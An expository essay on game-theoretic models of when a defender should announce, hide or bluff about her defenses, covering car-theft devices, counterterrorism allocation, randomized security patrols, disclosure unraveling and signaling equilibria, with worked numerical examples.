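# Secrecy, Disclosure and Deception about Defenses against Attackers

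## What a defender can announce, hide or fake

Anyone who guards something against an attacker has to decide whether to announce the defense, hide it or fake one. A car owner can fit an alarm with a light that blinks on the dashboard, hide a tracking device in the bodywork, or put a warning sticker on the window without installing an alarm. Ayres and Levitt studied one hidden device, the Lojack radio transmitter, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). It leaves no outward sign on the car. The City of San Diego's leaflet for motorists, *Anti-Theft Devices*, lists alarms at $150 to $1,000, tracking systems at $350 to $1,000 and warning decals at $2 to $5.

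Governments face the same choice over ports and power lines, software firms over their code, and AI companies over safeguards against misuse of their models. The defender ("she") is whoever does the protecting, and the attacker ("he") is whoever decides whether, where and how to attack.

### Truth, silence and bluff

A defender can give out correct information, incorrect information or none (Zhuang and Bier, 2011, *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*). *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) defines these options more formally. The defender chooses one of two defenses, a short-term expense such as police patrols or a lasting capital investment, and can then send a signal about her choice. Signaling the defense she chose is truthful disclosure, sending no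 signal is secrecy, and signaling the other defense is deceptive disclosure, or bluffing.

Other writers define these categories differently. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, start from a philosopher's definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief or preventing a true one. By that definition, the owner with the secret tracker and the owner with the empty sticker both deceive the thief. They then separate "hiding the real" from "showing the false", which is close to the distinction between secrecy and bluff. A defender can also tell the truth about some of her defenses and keep quiet about the rest, perhaps to steer attackers toward the places she has fortified. In some military models, that counts as deception. Here it counts as partial secrecy, since everything she says is true.

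Zhuang and colleagues assume that telling the truth costs a defender nothing, staying silent costs 1 unit and bluffing costs 2, because a bluffer must both hide the real defense and publicize a false one. These assumptions will not fit every case. An owner with no alarm pays nothing to stay silent and a few dollars to pretend to have one, while an army may have to spend a lot to keep a tank column hidden.

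### Four things to be open or quiet about

"Should she disclose her defense?" is too coarse a question, because there are several facts about a defense and she may want to treat them differently:

- That it exists. The blinking light tells a thief there is an alarm.
- How strong it is. The San Diego leaflet mentions 120-decibel sirens; a bank might advertise how many guards it employs.
- How it works. The same leaflet describes kill switches, which block the flow of fuel or electricity until the driver flips a concealed switch. A thief who knows that a car has one still has to find it.
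- Where it is at this moment. A police force can publish the number of patrol cars in a district and keep tonight's routes to itself.

The nature of a defense can partly determine what an attacker learns about it, and when. In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, the economist Steven Shavell (1991) contrasts iron bars on a window, which any thief can see from the street, with a safe, which he may discover only once he is inside. The bars reveal their existence, much of their strength and most of how they work, and the householder can do little to hide this. Shavell notes that the thief learns about the safe too late to choose another house because of it.

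Arguments about secrecy in software mostly concern how a defense works. Supporters of secrecy say that openness gives attackers a roadmap. Park and Park (2026) argue against secrecy in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they grant that this intuition is "not wrong". They add that AI companies have recently used similar reasoning to justify secrecy about their models.

### The basic game

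Game theorists model this as a short sequence of moves. First, chance determines a fact about the defender that the attacker cannot see. The defender then chooses a defense and a signal. The attacker observes the signal, revises his beliefs about the defender, and decides whether to attack. An attack either succeeds completely or fails completely, and the attacker sees which. In the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the round can then repeat, so the attacker uses what he learned in his next decision.

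He attacks when

chance of success × value of the target to him > cost of attacking.

The attacker's cost covers his time and tools, and can include the risk of arrest. What the defender tells him can change his decision only by changing the chance of success, the value or the cost he expects. An alarm sticker affects the chance of success, a notice that no tools stay in the van overnight affects the value, and a threat of prosecution affects the cost.

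Zhuang and colleagues calculate the attacker's chance of success as a/(a+e), where a is the attacker's effort and e is the strength of the defense. With an effort of 1, the attacker succeeds one time in three against a defense of 2, one time in five against a defense of 4, and one time in nine against a defense of 8. The second doubling reduces the chance by less than the first, and no finite defense reduces it to zero.

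The formula belongs to a family that economists also apply to lobbying, lawsuits, sports and wars. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe its assumptions in *Contest Functions*. Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so 1 against 2 gives the same odds as 10 against 20. In the general version, each effort has an exponent that reflects how much luck is involved. When the exponent is near zero, the outcome is almost pure chance, and as it grows, the chance that the side with more effort wins approaches certainty. The simple formula sets the exponent at 1. In a rival form, the logit, the odds depend on the difference between the efforts, so the attacker's odds are far worse at 10 against 20 than at 1 against 2. The fractions in the examples below therefore illustrate a way of reasoning and do not estimate anyone's real chance of stealing a car.

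Theorists can use the order of moves to represent whether a defense is disclosed. If the attacker sees the defense before he acts, they model the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower in a Stackelberg game. If she can also fix her defense in a way he believes, she has made a commitment. If he cannot see the defense, they treat the two sides as moving simultaneously, even if she built it years ago, because neither side knows the other's choice when making its own. Modeling a bluff requires a signaling game, in which the sender knows something about herself that the receiver does not.

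### What the attacker believes

That private fact is called the defender's type. It may be how effective her guards are, how much the target is worth, or what each defense costs her. *Hide or Show?* (Baumann, Denter and Friehe, 2019), for example, models a setting in which owners know what their property is worth but thieves do not, and the owners decide whether to let their precautions show.

Zhuang and colleagues give an example with two types of defender. A weak defender has a defense of 2, and an attack on it succeeds with probability 1/3. A strong defender has a defense of 4, and an attack on it succeeds with probability 1/5. The attacker is initially 90 percent sure that the defender is weak. If he attacks and fails, Bayes' rule implies that the failure alone should lower his confidence to about 88 percent.

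If 900 of 1,000 defenders are weak and 100 are strong, an attacker should start out 90 percent sure that the one he faces is weak. Attacks would fail against 600 of the weak defenders and 80 of the strong ones. After a failed attack, his belief should drop to 88 percent, because 600 of the 680 failures involve a weak defender. Had the attack succeeded, his belief would have risen to almost 94 percent, because 300 of the 320 successes involve a weak defender (the paper gives 0.93, rounded down to keep the computation small). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which revises a belief in proportion to how well each possibility predicted the evidence.

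The shift is small. Suppose the target is worth 20 to the attacker, as in their example, and an attack costs him 5. Before subtracting that cost, he can expect 20/3, or about 6.7, from attacking a weak defender and 4 from attacking a strong one, so he would attack only the weak one. If he is unsure which he faces but 90 percent confident that the defender is weak, he expects 6.4 and attacks. He would stop only once that confidence fell below 37.5 percent, which would take fifteen failures in a row, so a strong defender would wait a long time for experience alone to deter him.

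If only strong defenders send a signal, the attacker's belief that the defender is weak drops immediately from 90 percent to zero, but if weak defenders send it too, his belief stays at 90 percent. The value of an announcement therefore depends on who else would make it, and a weak defender has a strong incentive to copy a strong one.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose strong defenders put up a sign, weak ones do not, and the attacker leaves defenders with signs alone. If a sign is nearly free, this arrangement fails, because a weak defender who also values her property at 20 saves an expected loss of 6.7 by putting one up. Once everybody has a sign, the attacker is back to his 90 percent and attacks regardless. The arrangement holds if the sign costs a weak defender more than 6.7 and a strong one less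 than 4, which is the loss a strong defender expects if the attacker mistakes her for weak. Park and Park cite experiments that support the idea that people settle into equilibrium when they have experience or play repeatedly, but a burglar on a first job has done neither.

The game in this example is not zero-sum, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the attacker mistakes a strong defender for a weak one and attacks, he spends 5 to win 4 on average, and she loses 4 on average. If he learns the truth and stays away, he is better off by 1 and she by 4. In a zero-sum game, any news that helped him would hurt her by the same amount. Theorists who model a conflict as zero-sum therefore rule out the most obvious reason for telling an attacker the truth, which is that both sides can benefit.

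### Deterrent value and exploitable detail

In the model by Zhuang and colleagues, a signal changes what the attacker believes but not how strong the defense is. Real announcements can also weaken the defense they describe. We can separate an announcement's deterrent value (the attacks it prevents by telling the attacker about a defense) from its exploitable detail (the information that helps him get around the defense).

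Suppose the strong defender's announcement lets a careful reader cut her defense from 4 to 3.5. An attacker with a cost of 5 can now expect to win only about 4.4, so he stays away, whereas without the announcement he would have attacked. Another attacker, with better tools and a cost of only 2, attacks whether or not she publishes, and the announcement raises his chance of success from 20 to 22 percent. On these numbers she should still publish unless attackers of the second kind outnumber the first by more than nine to one. But if the announcement revealed enough to cut her defense to 2.5, the first attacker could expect to win 5.7 and would attack too, so she would gain nothing by publishing.

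A defender should often announce how strong her defenses are and keep the method secret. But anybody can claim to have strong defenses, and the claim would frequently need details of the method to be believable.

Car trackers show that attackers can exploit merely knowing that a type of defense exists. According to *Tracking devices*, an advice page from Lichfield District Council in England, many thieves park a stolen car somewhere for a while and wait to see whether the police turn up. To take this precaution, they need only know that some cars have trackers.

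Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, consider a harder case from counterterrorism, a dataset of the plots that a government has broken up. Terrorist groups see their own failures but not those of similar groups, so publishing the data could teach them a good deal about why plots fail. The data would also be invaluable to researchers, and some of what they learned would strengthen the defense. In an example Shapiro and Siegel give from border control, two analysts used public performance data on fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could get past the American entry system by degrading the quality of his prints. The analysts also found a remedy. Taking more fingerprints from anyone whose prints came out poor improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The analysts could not have found the flaw or the remedy if the government had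 withheld the data.

A visible defense may send an attacker to another target, which limits its deterrent value. Shavell calls this the diversion effect and distinguishes it from deterrence proper, which reduces theft overall. A householder who puts up bars may feel almost certain of sending the thief elsewhere, yet if every house had bars, theft might fall by only half. A single hidden safe diverts nobody, since no thief knows about it, but if most households buy one, thieves learn from experience that houses tend to have safes, and stealing pays less everywhere. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, raise the same worry about terrorism, which they call risk transfer, and point out that the new target may be one the defender values highly.

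### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorist can use a model to show that bluffing or silence benefits the defender under stated assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on. In the runs by Zhuang and colleagues, changing only the attacker's cost can change which signal the defender should send. Such models don't establish how common those conditions are in practice. Park and Park, who call their own models "necessarily stylized", know of no rigorous empirical test of the case against obscurity. One likely reason, they suggest, is that nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its owner had closed it.

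Laboratory experimenters can fix the payoffs, control what each attacker sees and record every choice, so the lab is the best place to test whether people update their beliefs and call bluffs as the theory predicts. However, the attackers are usually volunteers who play for modest sums and don't risk prison if they guess wrong.

Field researchers count real crimes. Ayres and Levitt, for instance, studied how car theft changed where Lojack became available. A deterred attack leaves no record, so field researchers have to infer it by comparing places or periods that may differ in other ways. They also have to check whether the crime moved elsewhere. Morral and Jackson describe deterrence as poorly measured and poorly understood.

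Interviewers can ask offenders what they noticed, what they ignored and what they thought was fake, which can't be learned from crime figures. But they mostly reach offenders whom the police have caught, and they rely on those offenders to remember accurately and answer honestly.

Only a company itself sees attacks on its systems from the inside, but it chooses what to publish in its reports and cannot list the attacks it missed. Shapiro and Siegel describe the same gap in terrorism research, where an analyst without a count of all attempts cannot tell whether a year with few known attacks means that the defense worked or that few people tried.

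## Models in which announcing defenses pays

Much of the game-theoretic work on terrorism advises defenders to disclose their defenses, as Zhuang and colleagues point out. A defender who moves first and openly can build the same defense she would have chosen in secret, and an attacker who had already guessed that choice correctly would respond as before. Disclosure therefore leaves her no worse off, and it lets her choose a different defense with his reaction in mind. Economists call this a first-mover advantage. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, prove that it exists if the attacker has only one best response to the defense she would have chosen in secret. (If he had several, he might pick one that hurts her more.) Zhuang and Bier conclude that she should generally advertise her defenses.

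### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender buys e units of defense at a cost of 1 per unit. An attack costs the attacker 3 and succeeds with probability 1/(1+e). A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 20.

Suppose the attacker can see e before he decides. He expects to win 10/(1+e), so attacking is no longer profitable once 10/(1+e) falls to 3, which happens at e = 7/3. He is indifferent at exactly that level, and slightly more defense deters him. The defender spends about 2.33 and suffers no attack. If she spent slightly less than 7/3, he would attack, and she would lose another 20 × 3/10 = 6 on average.

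Now suppose he cannot see e. She would like to build 7/3 and have him stay away, but this is not an equilibrium. If she were confident he would stay away, she would save her money and build nothing. He can work this out, and an attack against no defense is certain to succeed and nets him 7.

There is no equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks, either. If the defender knew he would attack, she would minimize 20/(1+e) + e by choosing a defense e of about 3.47. His expected winnings against that defense would be only 2.24, less than the attack costs him, so he would not attack.

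The remaining possibility is that he attacks with some probability q:

- He is willing to go either way only if e = 7/3.
- She is willing to build 7/3 only if the last bit of defense saves her as much as it costs. Her expected cost is 20q/(1+e) + e, so extra defense reduces her losses at a rate of 20q/(1+e)², which must equal 1.
- Since 1+e = 10/3, this gives 20q = 100/9, so q = 5/9.

Under secrecy, her expected cost is 7/3 for the defense plus 5/9 × 6 for the attacks, or 5.67 in total. This is more than double her cost under openness, even though she builds the same defense. The extra 3.33 comes from attacks he makes because he knows she would be tempted to skimp if he never attacked. He breaks even on average in both cases, so openness helps her without hurting him.

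### Which targets to protect in public

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, extend the argument to a defender who has several locations to protect and does not know how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees how she has divided her resources and attacks the location with the highest expected payoff for him. Bier and colleagues find that she still prefers her allocation to be public.

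Bier (2005), in a summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, explains why announcing defenses can pay. By announcing that she has protected her most valuable sites, the defender can steer the attacker toward sites where an attack would do less damage, or deter him altogether if he has a better alternative to attacking. For the same reason, heavily fortifying a minor site can push attacks toward a site she values more, so she may do better to leave the minor site undefended.

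The advice to announce defenses is for a defender who has allocated her resources well. Bier notes that a defender who has protected minor sites and neglected major ones might prefer secrecy, because publicity would direct attackers to the major ones. Bier cites complaints that Wyoming was receiving more antiterrorism money per person than New York. If the critics were right about the risks, the government had little to gain from publicizing that allocation.

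Separate owners who divert attackers to one another tend to overspend on defense, because each responds to the others' defenses by adding to their own. In Bier's account, a single authority over all the sites would buy less protection and have lower total costs.

In these models the attacker only chooses where to strike. Zhuang and Bier also let him choose how hard to try, and they find that more defense can provoke more effort. In one version of their model, the chance of damage is a/(10(a+d+c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's investment and c is the security the target had to begin with. If damage is worth 500 to the attacker and c is 1, his best effort is about 6 when the defender invests nothing. His effort rises as she invests more, peaks at 12.5 when she has invested 11.5, and then falls, reaching zero when she has invested 49. His extra effort never fully makes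 up for her investment, and the chance of damage falls from 8.6 percent to 5 percent as his effort doubles. Attacks may therefore become more determined after a defender announces a moderate defense, but this doesn't show that the defense has failed.

### Committing to odds

A defender with too few guards to cover every target can still commit to the odds that each target will be guarded. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomize their road checkpoints and the terminals that bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. A similar program, IRIS, assigns federal air marshals to flights. Both programs are built on Stackelberg games, in which the attacker watches long enough to learn the odds and then picks a target.

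Real attackers may not watch the defenses before attacking, since surveillance is costly and undercover officers are hard to spot. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) therefore compare public commitment with simultaneous play, in which the attacker chooses a target without knowing the defender's odds of guarding each one. They explain that a defender who commits to the best odds never does worse than in simultaneous play, assuming that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one she prefers. She can generally ensure this by adjusting the odds slightly.

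They also prove that in many security games the best odds to announce are still equilibrium odds when the attacker can't see them, so the defender can use the same odds without knowing whether anyone is watching. In the worked example, likewise, e is 7/3 in both versions and only the attacker's behavior differs. The result requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport dogs meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours.

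When the condition fails, commitment can help the defender a great deal. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one patrol can guard either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attack on target 1 barely hurts the defender, leaving her with a payoff of 9 or 10, but an attack on target 2 leaves her with −2 or −3. The attacker has little interest in targets 3 and 4.

If she commits to guarding each pair half the time, targets 1 and 2 are equally attractive to him. He attacks target 1, and her payoff averages 9.5. Without commitment, she always guards 1 and 2 because she has no reason to guard targets he will never attack. He then does better at target 2, and her payoff is −2. The public plan works because it sends half of her patrols to targets nobody wants to attack, and she could not keep to it in secret. In the games that Korzhyk and colleagues simulated, the solutions with and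 without commitment very rarely differed when the attacker could hit only one target, but differed fairly often when he could hit several at once.

Committing to a particular placement of resources is riskier than committing to the odds of each placement. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies contests in which two sides divide their resources among several battlefields, and the side that sends more to a battlefield wins it. Before the contest, one side can publicly and irrevocably place resources on a battlefield, and the other must match them or withdraw. If each battlefield is worth the same to both sides, the weaker side never gains from this, but the stronger side sometimes can by placing more on one battlefield than its opponent has in total. When the two sides' priorities differ, the weaker side can also gain, because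 its opponent may give up a battlefield it cares little about.

### Publishing the odds, hiding the assignment

A defender who announces the probability that each target is guarded still has to hide where the guards are on a given day. Bier explains why with the example of air marshals. If a marshal could be divided into fractions, it might be best to put a fraction on every flight and tell everyone. If there were enough marshals for every flight, letting passengers see their weapons might deter hijackers better than concealing the weapons. But there are too few marshals, and a hijacker who knew which flights had them would choose a flight without one.

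*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a numerical example. In a zero-sum game, a defender has two guards and four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if the target has a guard and loses 2 if it does not. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 with a guard and loses 1 without.

The defender does best by covering targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. Her average payoff is then zero wherever the attacker strikes (at target 1, for example, 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0), and she can publish these odds without harm. If she also had to publish each day's assignment, her best option would be to guard targets 1 and 2 every day and lose 1 at target 3 or 4.

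A leak does not have to reveal the whole assignment to hurt her. Suppose the attacker learns only whether target 1 has a guard today. Her payoff now depends on how she combines the guards, as well as on the odds for each target:

| How she assigns the two guards | Average payoff with no leak | Average payoff if he can see target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
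| The same coverage, spread over all six possible pairs | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always target 1, plus target 2 (5/9), target 3 (2/9) or target 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Under the first plan, an attacker who looks at target 1 always learns where to attack. If it has a guard, targets 3 and 4 are empty, and if it doesn't, he can attack target 1 itself. Under the third plan, he learns nothing by looking at target 1, because it always has a guard. Xu and colleagues prove that this plan is the best available against that leak, but under it the defender loses 1/3 even on days when nobody is looking.

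A defender rarely knows which target an attacker will watch. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) describes two rangers who patrol four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, following one of three plans chosen at random. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify one that will be empty in the afternoon. When guards are scarce, seeing whether one area is guarded unavoidably reveals something about the others, because a guard in one place is missing from another. Standard algorithms make this worse because, to save computation, they randomize among only a handful of plans.

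Their remedy is to keep each target's coverage unchanged and otherwise make the schedule as random as possible. This has an advantage over a schedule built around a suspected leak, which an attacker could exploit by spreading false hints about what he is watching to draw guards away from the target he wants.

### When to announce where enforcement is

In some cases even the assignment of defenses is worth announcing. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether a teacher should tell students exactly what an exam will cover, and uses police and speeding drivers as a metaphor.

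Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know where the police are, speeding on any given mile carries an expected fine of $20. A driver who values speeding at $15 a mile slows down for all 100 miles, so announcing the locations would be a mistake, because this driver would then slow down for only 10. But a driver who values speeding at $30 a mile speeds on all 100 miles when the locations are secret, and announcing them gets this driver to slow down for 10.

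The police should therefore hide the locations of patrols when the average threat is enough to deter drivers, and announce them when it isn't. If the average threat would deter only some drivers, hiding the patrols prevents more speeding as long as those drivers are more than a tenth of the total. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning difficult need to know exactly what the test requires, or the incentive will be too weak to make them study, while abler students learn more if anything might be on the test.

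The police can also concentrate patrols in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that intermittent bursts of heavy enforcement can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime. On the same road, the police could watch 20 miles every other day and none on the days between. On crackdown days the expected fine is $40 a mile, so even the stubborn driver slows down for the whole road. He therefore slows down for an average of 50 miles a day, compared with 10 when the police announce fixed locations. Drivers must know that a crackdown is on but not where the patrols are.

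### Why attackers may read silence as weakness

In the models so far, the attacker could observe the defense or the odds directly. But often he sees only what the defender chooses to show him. Economists have studied the same problem in companies that decide whether to reveal their quality to customers or investors, and they find that under some conditions nearly all companies disclose it.

Suppose five banks have vaults of strength 1 to 5, and each can pay an independent inspector to certify its vault. If all stay silent, robbers assume a strength of 3, the average. The strongest bank gains by publishing its certificate. Robbers then know that the silent banks average only 2.5, so the bank with strength 4 publishes too. The average falls to 2, then 1.5, until only the weakest bank is silent and everyone knows which it is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* describes this process, known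 as unraveling, for companies.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) credit the result to Grossman and Milgrom, who published separate proofs in 1981. According to the slides, the result assumes that the company always has the information, that the market knows this, and that disclosure is free. The information must also be verifiable. A certificate of strength 5 meets this condition because a weak bank cannot obtain one, unlike a sign claiming that strength, which a weak bank can put up.

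When these assumptions are relaxed, some banks have reason to stay silent. If getting a certificate costs a bank as much as losing 1.2 points of perceived strength, the process stops early. The bank with strength 3 would gain only 1 point over the average of the three weakest, so all three stay silent. If some banks have never had an inspection, robbers can't tell whether a silent bank has no result to publish or is hiding a bad one.

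Unraveling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news, and *Silence is Safest* explains that it can fail when the sender is unsure what the audience wants. Defenders may well be unsure whether a certificate of strong defenses would deter an attacker or attract one. Bier observes that some computer hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and that terrorists may get more publicity from hitting a hard target.

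### Testing the premises

The case for disclosure depends on the assumptions that the attacker sees the defense and believes what he is told about it, that the defender cannot go back on her commitment, that she has no private information worth protecting, that disclosure takes few resources, and that the details do not help the attacker. The worked example shows roughly how far each assumption can fail.

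A few attackers who check the defense can keep the defender honest toward all of them. Suppose that one potential attacker in seven checks and the rest decide by reasoning alone. If the defender skimps, those who check will attack. The best she could do by skimping is to spend 0.69 on defense and lose an average of 1.69 to them, a total of 2.38, which is slightly more than the 2.33 it costs to deter everyone. The other attackers can work out that she won't skimp, so they have nothing to gain by attacking. Attackers are harder to convince when they have nothing to check. Bier considers it reasonable to assume that attackers can see expensive building works, but notes that they may learn little about security plans for a short event until just before it starts.

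The defender's commitment has to be binding because, once the attacker has gone elsewhere, she could save the whole 2.33 by dismantling the defense. If he expects her to do that, the announcement is worthless. A concrete barrier is more believable than a promise of extra patrols because it is harder to take back. Some commitments are almost impossible to make believable. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether air marshals could fly parts of their tours as ordinary passengers, which would give the scheduler more freedom. The marshals would have to convince hijackers that they would do nothing during a hijacking while flying as passengers.

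Private information matters mainly when it belongs to the defender. Zhuang and colleagues report that in earlier work by Zhuang and Bier, the defender still preferred disclosure when the attacker had private information. In their 2007 paper, Zhuang and Bier had expected that reasonable departures from common knowledge would barely change their results. This proved too optimistic, because in their later models a defender with private information can do better by hiding or bluffing. Bier points out that a defender may also reveal which sites she values most by protecting them.

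Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it costs something. In the worked example it saves the defender 3.33, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for an inspection or any other proof the attacker would accept. The relevant cost is that of proving the claim, which is usually much higher than that of making it.

In the example, announcing can still cost less than secrecy even if it reveals details the attacker can exploit. If publishing let him cancel half of the defender's protection, she would have to buy twice as much to deter him. That would cost 4.67, still less than the 5.67 she can expect to pay under secrecy. Secrecy becomes cheaper only if he can cancel more than about 59 percent. The defender can absorb some loss because she can always buy more of the same defense. She can't do this with a concealed kill switch, because a thief who knows where it is can flip it.

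## Models in which hiding or bluffing pays

In the worked example above, the attacker knew the defender's type and could work out how much defense she had built. When he doesn't know her type, an honest announcement may reveal it, and some defenders would rather keep it hidden.

In their 2011 paper, Zhuang and Bier study this problem in a single-round game. The defender should always tell the truth if the attacker already knows her type and truth is the cheapest signal. If he doesn't know her type, silence or a bluff can leave her better off than the truth would, even after the extra cost. Zhuang and colleagues identify two motives for hiding or bluffing. A defender may want to pass for a type that attackers find less inviting, because it is better defended or has less to steal. Or she may want to set herself apart from a type they find more inviting.

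### Pooling and separating

In a pooling equilibrium, different types of defender send the same signal, so the attacker learns nothing from it and keeps his prior, the belief he started with. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so he learns which type he faces. In the first section's alarm-sign example, the types pooled when signs were nearly free and separated when a sign cost weak defenders more than it saved them.

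In intermediate cases, weak defenders copy strong ones only some of the time, so the signal makes the attacker more confident that the defender is strong, but not certain.

Pooling can protect the defenders he would single out if he could, sometimes at the expense of strong ones he would have left alone.

### A bluff that works

In one case that Zhuang and colleagues computed, a bluff can succeed against an attacker who expects it. The defender chooses between patrols, which give a defense of 2 for the current period only, and a barrier, which gives 1 but keeps half its strength for the next period. The target is worth 20 to both sides, and an attack costs the attacker 8.

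Nine in ten defenders can run patrols at no extra cost. For the rest, patrols cost 4, perhaps because their constituents dislike short-term spending. The attacker can't tell which kind of defender he faces.

Under the formula from the first section, he can expect 20/3, or about 6.7, from attacking a target with patrols, so he would leave it alone. He can expect 10 from attacking a target with only a new barrier, so he would attack it. The tenth defender compares three options for the first period:

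- She can run patrols and say so. This costs her 4 and he stays away.
- She can build a barrier and say so. The signal is free, but he attacks and she loses 10 on average.
- She can build a barrier and claim to have patrols. The bluff costs 2 and he stays away.

The bluff is the cheapest of the three. The attacker knows that one claim in ten is false but can't tell which claims are false. Attacking someone who claims to have patrols is worth 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 to him, less than the 8 that an attack costs.

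Bluffing works only while most defenders who claim to have patrols really have them. If more than 40 percent of them were bluffing, an attack on a claimant would be worth more than 8 to the attacker, and he would attack them all. Honest defenders would then suffer too, so they have a reason to want bluffers exposed.

### Silence as a signal

Silence can reveal a defender's type as well as hide it. Suppose that the weak and strong defenders from the first section, whose patrols have strengths of 2 and 4, play a game that lasts two periods. When an attack costs 4, Zhuang and colleagues find an equilibrium in which weak defenders announce their patrols in the first period and strong ones pay 1 to say nothing. The attacker attacks both in that period, but he learns from the silence who is strong and leaves the strong defenders alone in the second. Each strong defender pays 1 to avoid a later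 loss worth 3.6 to her today, which she would not do if she cared little about the future.

Here the defender keeps quiet about her defense to reveal her type, which is roughly the opposite of the usual reason for secrecy. Weak defenders seem to have reason to do the same. By giving up 1, as a strong defender does, a weak defender who passed for a strong one would avoid a later loss worth about 6. Zhuang and colleagues rule this out by recalculating the attacker's belief whenever a defender changes her signal, as if he would notice that weak defenders had gone quiet too. Under the standard definition of equilibrium he cannot notice, so weak defenders would copy the silence and it would no longer reveal the defender's type. The bluff about patrols does not have this problem.

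Copying does appear in their results when the attack cost rises to 6. Strong defenders always stay silent, and weak ones stay silent a third of the time. Out of 1,000 defenders, 100 strong and 300 weak ones are then silent, so the attacker is 75 percent sure that a silent defender is weak. Attacking her is worth 0.75 × 6.7 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 to him, the same as the attack cost, and he attacks 85 percent of the time. The 15 percent chance of avoiding an attack saves a weak defender 1 on average in the first period, which equals the cost of staying silent. He always attacks defenders who announce their patrols, because only weak ones do.

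The table shows how the results depend on the cost of an attack and on what the attacker does not know.

| Cost of an attack | He doesn't know how effective her patrols are | He doesn't know how valuable her target is | He doesn't know what her defenses cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Truth | Truth | Not computed |
| 4 | Strong defenders stay silent in period 1 | Defenders with low-value targets stay silent in period 1 | Truth |
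| 6 | Strong defenders stay silent, weak ones sometimes copy them | Truth | Defenders with costly patrols bluff in period 2 |
| 8 | Truth | Not computed | Defenders with costly patrols bluff in period 1 |
| 10 | Not computed | Not computed | Truth |

Hiding and bluffing help the defender only in the middle of each column, where the attacker's decision depends on which type of defender he thinks he faces. Defenders tell the truth at both ends, because no signal will stop attacks that are very cheap and no signal is needed when attacks are expensive enough.

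### When the attacker sees last year's defense

In all the cases in the table, the attacker learns at the start of the second period what the defender really did in the first. If she claimed to use patrols but built a barrier, he then knows which type she is, so she can't benefit from deceiving him about it again.

The defender can still come out ahead, because the bluff gives her time to build a defense that works without it. When an attack costs 8, half of her first barrier survives into the second period, and adding a new one gives her a defense of 1.5. An attack is then worth exactly what it costs the attacker, and he stays away even though he knows the truth.

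When the attack cost is 6, the bluff comes in the second period instead. Neither type of defender can deter the attacker in the first period, so both build barriers and are attacked. In the second period, patrols added to the old barrier are enough to deter him, and the defender with costly patrols pretends to have them. Attacking a defender who claims to have patrols is worth 5.94 to the attacker, just under the cost. If bluffers made up more than an eighth of defenders, attacking would be worth more than it costs, whereas the limit in the earlier case was 40 percent.

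Zhuang and colleagues also model a case in which past defenses stay hidden and, for simplicity, the attacker does not see how earlier attacks turned out. With an attack cost of 9, the defender with costly patrols now bluffs in both periods. How long a bluff can last therefore depends partly on the kind of defense. A passerby may eventually notice that a camera housing is empty, but an outsider may never learn how many analysts watch the footage.

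### Protection that points to the weak spot

A defender can also reveal a secret through how she allocates resources. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who divides resources between sites before a terrorist group decides where to strike. If she puts more into a very vulnerable site, an attack there will do less harm, but the group may infer from the extra protection that the site is vulnerable and become more likely to attack it.

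In an example with invented numbers, a defender has ten guards for two equally valuable sites, and the attacker will strike one of them. At an ordinary site, an attack succeeds 70 percent of the time with no guards, and each guard reduces this by 5 percentage points. At a fragile site, an attack succeeds 92 percent of the time with no guards, and each guard reduces this by only 2 points. The second site is ordinary. The first is ordinary with probability 3/4 and fragile with probability 1/4, and only the defender knows which.

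Suppose the defender openly places her guards according to what she knows about the sites. If both sites are ordinary, she puts five guards at each, and an attack on either succeeds 45 percent of the time. If the first site is fragile, she sends all ten guards there. That reduces the attacker's chance of success there to 72 percent, but he can tell from the guards that the site is fragile and attacks it anyway.

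She would do better to place five guards at each site, because the attacker would then think both were ordinary and choose between them at random. His average chance of success would be 63.5 percent (82 percent at the fragile site and 45 percent at the other). But if she always did this, he would realize that one of two evenly guarded sites might be fragile, so the separating plan would fail.

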